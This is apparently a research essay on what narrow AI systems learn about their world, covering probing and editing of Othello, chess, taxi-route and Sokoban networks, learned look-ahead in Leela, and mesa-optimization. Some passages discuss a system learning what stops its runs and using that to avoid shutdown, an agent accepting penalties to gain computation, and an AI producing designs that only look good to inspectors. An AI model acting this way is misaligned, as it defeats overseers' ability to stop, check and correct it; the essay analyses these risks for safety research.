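Suppose a program diagnoses infection from a patient's temperature. Data on how often infection and fever occur together don't show which one causes the other. This matters once patients start taking a drug that lowers fever. If infection causes fever, a normal temperature is no longer a sign of health, though it still would be if fever caused infection. A program that is given information about the drug and continues to make the best possible diagnoses must represent the direction of cause and effect correctly.

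Richens and Everitt prove more generally that, for almost all decisions of this kind, an agent that chooses optimally after every change in a large class must have learned the full causal model of the variables that influence its score. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, the model may be slightly wrong. This is consistent with the result about immediate goals, which concerned many goals in one fixed environment rather than one goal in a varying environment. A protein classifier that only has to work on data like its training data can therefore use a less complete causal model than one that must keep working when the laboratory equipment changes.

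In 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the causal result to sequences of decisions, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026). The paper also notes that all of these proofs assume the agent has been told its task or its circumstances. An agent that must work them out itself has to keep the relevant information in memory.

### Closed and open environments

Each theorem covers only the environment that contains the goals. In Go, the states are board positions, and the only uncertain transitions are the opponent's replies. A program whose single goal is to win doesn't meet the assumptions of Richens and colleagues, because nobody can ask it to reach other positions. A program that could do this would need an accurate model of Go, including how its opponent tends to play. It would not need to know anything about its operators, because no move affects them and no position depends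 on them. Superhuman play would require a more accurate model of Go, but the model would not have to cover anything outside the game.

Go is a closed environment, in which fixed rules and a known set of states cover everything that affects success. Other narrow tasks take place in the open world. A program that sets prices for a shop may have only one objective, profit, and two actions, raising and lowering prices. But its results depend on customers, suppliers, competitors and perhaps regulators, and it needs to model how these affect one another to stay profitable through a shortage or a rival's discount. Its task therefore requires a broader model than many games do, even though its objective and actions are narrower.

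Coding falls in between. Programming languages have fixed rules, but a system like Composer 2 also runs commands on computers with limited memory and works for people who don't state everything they want. If it can request more processors for a slow job, it may need to predict what extra computing power would do to get the best possible results on long tasks. This is close to the first of Carlsmith's two questions about strategic awareness. His other question, about being switched off, is relevant to the task only in some set-ups. If operators stop runs that use too much memory, a competent agent has to learn this, but if they stop runs at random moments, knowing that may not change which action is best.

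Knowledge of this kind is much narrower than an understanding of money, influence or the company that built the system, but it may be useful beyond the task. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model of an environment is enough, in principle, to pursue any well-defined goal there, including goals the system was not trained on. If a system learned what stops its runs because this helped it finish its work, it could use the same knowledge to avoid being stopped while pursuing a different goal.

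Applying the theorems to open environments is an extrapolation, because the real world has no finite list of states, changes over time, and allows irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database. Richens and colleagues think realistic environments will probably require even more of an agent, but they haven't proved it.

### Information in a policy and models used for planning

Even in a simple environment, the theorem doesn't establish that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for anything in particular. For example, a policy could be an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and every history. The experimenter could recover all the transition probabilities from the actions listed for her either-or goals, although looking up an action involves no prediction.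 An observer could forecast the table's choices by assuming that it plans, but because it only looks up actions, it is at best a doubtful case of agentic planning.

A table listing the right action for every situation and goal would be too big to store for any large environment. A neural network has to produce the same actions from far fewer numbers, and training may favour networks that calculate those actions from a model of the environment. This is a reason to expect some planning in systems that can achieve many goals that take many steps, but it is a weaker reason for a system with one goal, which needs a much smaller table.

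An agent that has a good world model but plans badly will fail at many goals, so an experimenter who looks only at its choices may underestimate its knowledge. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activations, can sometimes find such knowledge, and researchers have used them on networks trained on Othello and chess. To show that a network also searches through future moves, researchers have to change those activations and see whether its choices change to match.

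## World models learned from a single domain

Researchers studying what a network learns from a single kind of data have mostly trained networks from scratch on board games and street maps, because they can compare what each network learned with the true board or map.

### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, which change with every move.

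Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models), on written records of Othello games. Each record lists the squares the players chose, in order, and the network's only task was to predict the next square. It started from random weights, and nothing in its input indicated that the squares form a grid or that discs change colour.

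Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on games drawn from about 140,000 that people had played in championships. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% after training on championship games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorizing whole games can't explain these low error rates. When the researchers removed all random training games that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of the possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

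The researchers used probes to test whether Othello-GPT tracks the board. A transformer processes its input in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers ran the network on many games, recorded the activations after each move, and trained a probe to predict from them whether a given square was empty, black or white. They then tested the probe on other games. They also probed an untrained network for comparison, because even an untrained network preserves some information about the moves. For the network trained on random games, the best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of the untrained network. For the network trained on championship games, the lowest error was 9.4%.

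A successful probe shows that the activations contain information, but the network may not use it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

Li and colleagues therefore edited the board inside the network. They chose a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the adjustment in the later layers, which would otherwise partly restore the original colour from unedited activations. They then took the network's top *N* predictions, where *N* was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Measured against the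 altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In a second set of tests, the altered boards were positions that no legal game could reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorized responses to those positions, so it must have been applying something like the rules of Othello to the edited board.

### Mine, yours or empty

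The probe in these experiments was a small neural network, so it might have computed part of the board state itself. Simpler linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong about more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The same pattern of activations therefore means "black" on one turn and "white" on the next, and a linear probe for colour can't account for the switch. When they trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

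This also made the board easier to edit. Adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations turned an opponent's disc into the player's own, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Another addition erased a disc and reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents both the current position and which discs the latest move flipped.

However, the network's internal representation of the board does not explain all of its predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network often finds the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses shortcuts, since most empty squares are legal moves once the board is nearly full. Editing the board representation still changes its predictions late in the game, so it probably uses both the representation and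 shortcuts.

### Do different networks learn the same board?

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained each model twice, once from random weights and once after it had already learned from text. With all the random games, every version made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 random games, six of the seven did worse if they had first learned from text, so general knowledge did not help them learn the rules.

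Yuan and Søgaard also claim up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", meaning that a model can identify the right positions on a board without any training that connects it to one. The figure appears in their abstract and introduction, but the experiment they describe measures how similar two models' activations are, not whether a model can identify board positions. They learned a linear map from one model's activations on Othello games to another's, without specifying which activations belonged to the same moves. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the matched activations, which is 100% if two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The highest similarity was 97.2%, between BART and Mistral.

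High similarity shows that two models organize the games similarly, but both could be wrong about the board. The versions of BART and Mistral in this comparison had learned from only 20,000 random games and still made illegal moves about a third of the time. The edits to Othello-GPT are therefore better evidence of a world model than the 99% figure, although the low error rates show that many kinds of transformer can learn the rules.

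### Chess and the skill of the players

Probes had worked less well on the network trained on championship games, and Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the network had seen too few games. He trained two transformers on 16 million chess games that people had played on the website Lichess. The networks read the moves as text and predicted one character at a time. The larger network's moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and it won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

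Linear probes of this network's activations correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this internal board, Karvonen chose a piece it was about to move and deleted that piece from the board, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. The share of the network's moves that would be legal without that piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. The edit also blurred the positions of other pieces, which may be why it did not always work.

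Human games also depend on something that random Othello games lack, which is how good the players are. If *s* stands for the skill of the player to move, an ideal predictor would calculate

*p*(next move | record) = Σ *p*(next move | position, *s*) × *p*(*s* | record),

adding up over all levels of skill. The record contains only moves, so the predictor has to estimate skill from how well the players have played so far. Karvonen had the players' ratings from the Lichess database and used them to train a probe, though the network never saw them. The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network.

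Karvonen then subtracted the network's average activations in games between weak players from those in games between strong players, and added the difference to its activations as it played. From the normal starting position, this raised its win rate against Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting the difference cut it to 11.9%. Adding the difference helped much more in games that began with 20 random moves, raising the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves look like weak play, so the network predicts more weak moves. A network trained to imitate people can therefore play worse than it is able to, and its ordinary performance may not reflect everything it has learned.

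### An incoherent map of Manhattan

Legal moves and accurate probes can make a world model look better than it is. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are rarely full.

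"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (Vafa et al., 2024) describes transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, with pickup and drop-off points taken from real taxi rides. Each route consists of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southeast". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some transformers learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest under simulated variations in traffic, and some from random walks. All of them predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and probes recovered the taxi's current intersection in at least 91% of cases. The transformer trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new trips.

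Vafa and colleagues then introduced a test they call compression. Suppose a taxi can reach the same corner by two routes, with the same destination ahead. Any sequence of turns possible after one route is also possible after the other. The researchers had the network generate 30 continuations after one route, then checked the probability it gave each turn in them after the other route. The pair of routes failed if the probability of any turn was 1% or lower. In a separate test, they sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one to simulate a detour.

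| Training routes | Number of routes | Compression (perfect score 1) | Valid trips with a 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 8% |
| Shortest under simulated traffic | 31 million | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 100% |

The compression test is strict. A network that wrongly rejected 2% of continuations, each independently, would pass only about 55% of pairs. A network could therefore score 0.50 with a fairly good map, but the other scores would require wrongly rejecting about 7% to 10% of continuations, and the detours confirm that those networks had serious gaps.

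The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by each network's routes. The map for random walks contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was not just making occasional slips.

The two versions of Othello-GPT scored very differently on the same measures. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, only 5% of the championship network's games remained legal, compared with 97% for the other network. Experts avoid most of the positions that random players reach, so their games reveal less about the rules. The championship network was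 also trained on far fewer games, which could explain part of the difference.

### A good map with unreliable navigation

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the network trained on random walks and reached a more favourable conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the activations at least 90% of the time. To check that the network used this information, they tested 200 cases in which the taxi was one move from its destination. They changed the network's representation of the taxi's position to another intersection, from which a different turn led to the same destination. The network chose the right turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with never when they made no edit and 8% of the time when they inserted random intersections.

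Researchers also tested whether the taxi-navigation network represents the streets. They inserted an intersection into its activations, gave it a move, and checked which intersection's representation became more active. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets. The network therefore represents much of how moves change the taxi's position, which a probe for the current position alone can't establish. It also represents the direction of the destination. Removing that representation left its turns legal but made it much worse at reaching distant destinations.

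Beckmann and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the network's failure to keep track of the taxi's position. The activations for different intersections overlap, so when the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. The signal for the true position drops sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of the states in the training routes but 5.4% of those in the test that produced the strange map.

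In the compression test, the network often located both taxis correctly and still failed. Moving the destination further away, without changing the two initial routes, lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167, although the activations still encoded the correct corner in 99.8% of cases. The score thus depends on the difficulty of the remaining journey as well as on the map. Continually strengthening the signal for the true position raised the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691 and the share of successful trips in a severe detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of its position is therefore an important cause of the network's failures, but many failures remain after this correction.

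This defence doesn't apply to the networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on exact shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained with simulated traffic, compared with 99.6% for random walks by the same measure. Both networks had a compass, but almost none of their trips succeeded in the severe detour test. Simulated traffic provided more than ten times as many routes but didn't improve the results much, which suggests that variety in the training data matters more than the amount. A network that only has to produce shortest routes can do very well without learning what happens off them, much as the theorems about agents with limited goals would suggest.

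Network design and training also matter. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, a 2025 paper on the same taxi task, reports substantial gains from adding layers and hardly any from widening them. Its method trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size, a probe recovered the correct next intersection for 94.8% of moves with the extra training objective and 81.9% without it. However, success with detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%, so the more accurate map made little difference to navigation.

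### Orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits, but Isaac Newton's laws also explained the orbits and applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained on orbits would learn the laws behind them. They simulated many solar systems using Newton's laws and trained the network to predict the planets' positions from sequences of 1,000 observations. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

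They then fine-tuned the network on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. According to Newton, this is

*F* = *GMm*/*r*²,

where *M* and *m* are the masses of the sun and the planet, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the network had already learned to represent orbits in Newton's terms, a few examples should have been enough. Instead, its predicted forces were poor. When the researchers used a program to find the equation that best fitted its predictions, the result bore no resemblance to Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems gave different equations.

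One reason may be that the original task did not require the network to calculate the force. A planet's path depends on the sun's mass but hardly on the planet's own mass, since a heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is proportionally harder to move. A network can therefore predict the path without estimating the planet's mass, but it needs that mass to calculate the force. This doesn't obviously explain why the form of the law changes from one sample to another, which looks more like the result of using separate rules of thumb.

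Vafa and colleagues used a more general test, the inductive bias probe, on Othello as well. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on a small number of labelled games, and looked at how it labelled others. They did this many times with new labels and measured two probabilities:

- the probability that two games ending in the same position get the same label, which should be high;
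- the probability that two games ending in different positions get different labels, which should also be fairly high.

A network that gave every game the same label would get a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second. The researchers found that the networks tended to group positions with the same legal next moves, even when the boards differed. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi network, where 91% of intersections had activations closest to the average for intersections with the same exits. But this network also distinguished the individual intersections, and the grouping made its mistakes less harmful. When it confused two intersections, they often shared exits, so the turn it chose was often still legal. A bias towards legal moves therefore does not rule out a more detailed world model.

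*From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 reply to the orbit experiment, argues that the network lacked some simple assumptions about space and time. It reports that transformers can learn a Newtonian model if their design favours similar representations for nearby positions, continuous motion, and predictions that depend mainly on the recent past. None of these assumptions specifies the law of gravity, so the network still has to learn it from the orbits. Transformers can therefore learn the law from orbits when designed this way, but accurate prediction alone did not produce it in the original experiment.

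Researchers also train sequence models on proteins, genomes and chemical data, partly because they hope to learn about the processes that produced the data. Vafa and colleagues warn that drawing such lessons is risky if a model can predict well without a coherent representation of the domain. The orbit experiment supports the warning, because anyone who accepted the forces implied by the network's predictions would have learned false physics.

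### How far the learned models reach

Every feature that researchers recovered from these networks helps predict the training data. The board determines which moves are legal, the players' skill affects which moves they choose, and the taxi's position and destination affect its next turn. Researchers can only find the features they probe for, so the networks may represent other things. But a network that starts from random weights can't learn facts that had no effect on its training data.

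The chess network shows that a model can learn about more than its training data describe. Its training text described only moves, but it learned something about the players because their skill had affected the moves. A network trained only on a company's server logs could similarly learn when operators stop a job, if the stops leave a pattern in the logs. To judge what a specialized system could know, a developer therefore has to consider what influenced the data as well as what the data describe.

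None of this establishes that the networks plan. They were trained to predict the next move or turn, whether or not it was a good one, and the taxi network can use its compass to choose each turn without comparing routes. Training a system to win a game does more to encourage looking ahead.

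## Planning learned by agents trained on one game

A game-playing system may look ahead because its designers programmed a search into it or because it learned to during training. Only learned look-ahead shows that narrow training can create a planner.

### Search that designers build in

DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, searches for moves using built-in rules of the game. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, follows the same design, described in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025). A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the game's result. A separate program then explores sequences of moves from that position. It mostly explores moves that the network rated as probable or that lead to positions with good predictions, and it plays the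 move it visited most often. Training adjusts the network's move probabilities to match how often the search visited each move, so the network learns to predict which moves the search will favor, and the next search starts from better predictions.

MuZero runs the same kind of search on a learned model of the game. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) cite it as an example of what researchers usually mean by a planning agent. In both programs, a developer can identify the search code and switch it off. The remaining network picks a move in one pass, and its designers did not program it to look ahead.

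### When training should favour a learned search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) predicted which tasks would lead a network to develop its own search. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer because it searches for good weights. If training produces a network that is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer.

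One worry is that the network's objective may differ from the one used in training. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for red things instead of doors. In a maze with blue doors, it would then plan a competent route to the wrong object.

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain when search pays. Say that a task contains *N* different situations, each requiring its own policy. Training can do a total of *P* bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The network can do *x* bits of search itself whenever it meets a situation, but training has to spend *f*(*x*) bits to give it that ability. Each situation then receives

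(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits in total. Training has to divide its work among all the situations, while the network can devote its whole search to the one it is in. Another bit of search is therefore worth having as long as it costs training less than *N* bits. With a single situation, training might as well work out the answer in advance. With a million, even a very expensive search is worthwhile. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and one unrealistic assumption is that situations have nothing in common. In chess, a rule such as "castle early" helps in a great many positions.

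They expect several other features to matter:

- A bias towards simple solutions favours search on complicated tasks, because a general procedure for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze.
- A larger network makes search more likely, because it can represent a wider range of procedures.
- Memory that carries over from one step to the next favours search, because the network can continue an unfinished calculation.
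- A penalty on computing time favours rules of thumb that training has worked out in advance, and so does a very simple task such as tic-tac-toe.
- A search program outside the network reduces the need for one inside it.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could make learned search less likely by restricting each system's task, as in Drexler's proposal for many separate services. But *N* counts the situations a system faces, and even a very narrow subject can include many of them. Chess has more positions than any network could memorize, so a system trained only on chess can still face the diversity that favours search.

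### Time to think in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player moves around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 computer-generated levels with four boxes each. It learned from rewards alone, with no search program or explicit world model. The network has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries its internal state over to the next move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes. Three networks whose designs imitate planning algorithms solved between 56% and 84% of new four-box levels.

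Guez and colleagues forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board did not change during these steps, but the network kept computing, and success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network did not improve. The first network's improvement is what one would expect of a planner, although the researchers studied only behaviour and left open what happens inside the network.

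In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the same type of network and investigated why extra steps help. Six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. It is often easy to place the first box where it blocks the others. Taufeeque and colleagues are moderately confident that the extra time helps because it lets the network extend its plan far enough to avoid this mistake before making an irreversible push.

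The agent also creates delays of its own. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level. When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also replaced individual circles with the same number of steps standing still, and in at least 60% of levels the agent then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more. New agents trained with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving waited more and circled less. Training had apparently reinforced the circles because they gave the network time to compute.

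### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues tested whether the Sokoban network contains a plan. For each square of the grid, they trained one linear probe to read from the network's activations whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another probe predicted the agent's own steps. Both did far better than probes given only the board. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

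As the network computed, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, which resembles an efficient method called bidirectional search. In some levels the network first represented an obvious route that turned out to be impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra computing time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

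To find out whether the plan controls behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They edited the activations so that the squares on the short route were marked "never" and one square pointed towards the long route. When they edited the agent's path in the last layer, it solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% after random edits of similar size. When they edited the path of a box, it did so 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% after random edits.

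Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test, trying to change the direction of individual pushes on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. Their edits changed the direction of a push as intended 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if any alternative direction that avoided an obvious dead end is counted. Edits to the agent's own steps worked only 7.1% of the time. Bush and colleagues' near-perfect result for those steps therefore seems to depend partly on their simple levels, and in hard levels the plan for the boxes matters most.

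### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's policy network, a transformer with 109 million parameters, without its search program. The network computes move probabilities from a position in a single pass, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In a typical puzzle, the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent captures it, and the player's next move wins.

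Leela processes each square of the board separately, much as a language model processes tokens, so the researchers could look for the player's next move on the square where the piece would land. They made a small change to a puzzle, such as adding a pawn, that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied Leela's activations for one square from the altered puzzle into the original. Doing this at the landing square of the player's next move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing it at the most influential square unrelated to the puzzle's key moves lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average.

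In a transformer, components called attention heads move information between squares. One of Leela's heads often carries information from the landing square of the later move to that of the first. Deleting this single connection lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. A probe also predicted the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

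Jenner and colleagues examined only one sequence of moves in each puzzle and chose puzzles where looking ahead was especially likely to help. Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and reported that Leela uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence, though how much it does so depends heavily on the position.

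Leela is a less clear-cut case than the Sokoban agent because, although nobody programmed look-ahead into its network, the training targets came from a planner. Jenner and colleagues note that the network learned to match the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela. Hubinger and colleagues expected an external search program to reduce the need for an internal one. In Leela it may have increased that need, because a network that has to predict the result of a search in one pass benefits from doing some of the search itself.

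### Solutions the network finds and discards

Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela often looks ahead correctly and then plays something else. They read off the move the network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output didn't. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. The same squares and connection were important, and a probe could still predict the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles Leela solved.

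The forgotten solutions were mostly aggressive. In 87.3% of these puzzles the player had to give up material, and in 68.3% Leela played a quiet move instead. The researchers therefore adjusted the activations in a late layer to make the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the change also made Leela fail some puzzles it had previously solved.

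When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so a badly chosen training objective doesn't explain the failures. Leela had probably never seen these positions in training and applied a preference for safe play that works in most games. Assuming that Leela always acts on its look-ahead would lead to wrong predictions in thousands of puzzles, and judging it only by its moves would underestimate how far ahead it can see.

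### Search or rules of thumb

These measurements do not prove that the networks search. Taufeeque and colleagues say that a network has a plan if its activations encode a sequence of future actions and editing those activations changes what it does. In their definition, a network searches if it generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. They are confident that the Sokoban network has a plan but conclude with low confidence that it does not search.

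The researchers looked for a value that the network assigns to each plan and did not find one. The levels that needed more thinking time were also not the ones where A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more possibilities. The network might instead extend a route square by square according to learned rules and repair it when it meets a wall, which would also produce plans that improve with time. With a modified output stage, the network solved long but simple zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide and failed from 16 upwards, however much time it had. A general search procedure should not have such a sharp limit.

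Other evidence, however, implies that the network evaluates plans in some way, although it may do this by recognizing bad patterns rather than by comparing scores. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the network abandons a poor route for a better one, and it also revises its plans when walls appear or disappear during a level. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it usually returned to a good plan once they stopped forcing a bad one on it, and that it resisted edits that would push a box into an obvious dead end.

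Whether the Sokoban agent is a planner depends on the definition. It is a good candidate for an agentic planner in Carlsmith's sense, which requires only something close enough to choosing actions by their predicted results. Nobody has shown that it is an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define one, a system that has an explicit objective and searches over alternatives. The difference could matter for safety, because an agent with an explicit objective might pursue it competently in unfamiliar situations where a collection of rules would fail.

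### Planning confined to the board

Narrow training can produce planning, and in Sokoban it did so from rewards alone. But no experiment has found anything in these agents that represents the world outside the game, and there is little reason to expect it. Leela's input describes the pieces and a few facts such as whether castling is still allowed. Its training games came from self-play, so they lack the traces of human skill that Karvonen found in a network trained on people's games. The Sokoban agent sees walls, boxes, targets and itself. It could perhaps have learned that a level ends after 120 steps, a limit the researchers imposed, but it could not learn anything about the researchers from that.

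The walking in circles comes closest to power-seeking, since the agent accepts a small penalty to obtain more computation. Carlsmith's test for strategic awareness is whether a system can predict what more computing power would do for it. The Sokoban agent need not make such a prediction. Training reinforced circling before a difficult push because it led to more solved levels, so the agent could have acquired the habit without representing computers or its own thinking.

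## What a system can learn about the world outside its domain

The Sokoban agent could learn almost nothing about its makers because its puzzles contained hardly any information about them. Most training data contains more, and a system's strategic awareness depends partly on what it can learn from its training data about people, computers and itself.

A system could know a lot about AI without knowing that it is an AI itself. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) call this missing knowledge self-locating knowledge. They compare a system without it to an actor with amnesia who reads a newspaper story about himself. If the story says the actor must take medicine every day, he won't look for any until it occurs to him that he may be that actor.

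### Four kinds of training data

| Training data | Information about people | Information about computers and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Records of board games | The players' skill and habits, if people played the games | Almost none |
| Protein sequences | Which organisms biologists choose to study | Perhaps the typical errors of sequencing machines |
| Source code | What users and companies want from software | How programs start, stop and obtain memory, and how developers train and test AI models |
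| Scientific papers | In some fields, studies of behaviour, institutions and persuasion | In computer science, descriptions of AI systems and how researchers test them |

Game records and protein sequences contain only traces of people, which are hard to interpret without other knowledge. Chess players make worse moves when they are short of time, so a network trained only on the moves could learn that play tends to get worse late in some games, but it couldn't learn what a clock is. Protein databases hold many sequences from humans and disease-causing microbes because biologists study these more than most organisms. A network trained only on the sequences could learn that these kinds are common, but not that biologists exist. It could learn about biologists if developers also trained it on the written notes that often accompany the sequences.

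Source code contains a good deal of ordinary language. Programmers write comments and documentation to explain what a program is for, and a function name such as "refund_customer" would reveal something about commerce even without the comments. A large collection of code also includes AI software, such as scripts that divide a training run among many processors or stop a job that has used up its time. These scripts are relevant to both of Carlsmith's questions, about computing power and about being switched off. Berglund and colleagues list code on GitHub, along with academic papers and tweets, among the documents that describe how developers train and test language models. A developer who trains a system only on code therefore still gives it information about AI, unless she also removes the AI software.

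Collections of scientific papers vary more in how much they cover people and institutions. A collection limited to organic chemistry would mention universities and funders but contain little about how people gain influence, while one covering every field would include research on that subject. Either way, a network may not learn everything in its data, as the Manhattan experiments showed with streets.

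### Withholding information about people

Some researchers have proposed withholding this information from AI systems. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), recommends more work on safe AI that doesn't model human preferences, judgement or behaviour. Both researchers were affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky had criticized under its earlier name.

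One argument for limiting what an AI knows about people is that its work is then easier to check. Suppose an AI designs a transit network for a city and inspectors review the design. If the AI knows nothing about people, a design that looks good to the inspectors probably is good, but an AI with a model of what people approve of may have found a design that only looks good.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a tenth of the designs are good, and inspectors pass 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. Half of the designs they pass are then good. If the AI knows what inspectors look for and 80% of its bad designs pass, only one in nine passed designs is good.

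Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a programming error could do more harm in a system with an accurate model of human psychology, because the system could more easily hide its activity or exploit people's mistakes. They think a system that predicts people is also slightly more likely to develop parts that act like agents, because people are agents.

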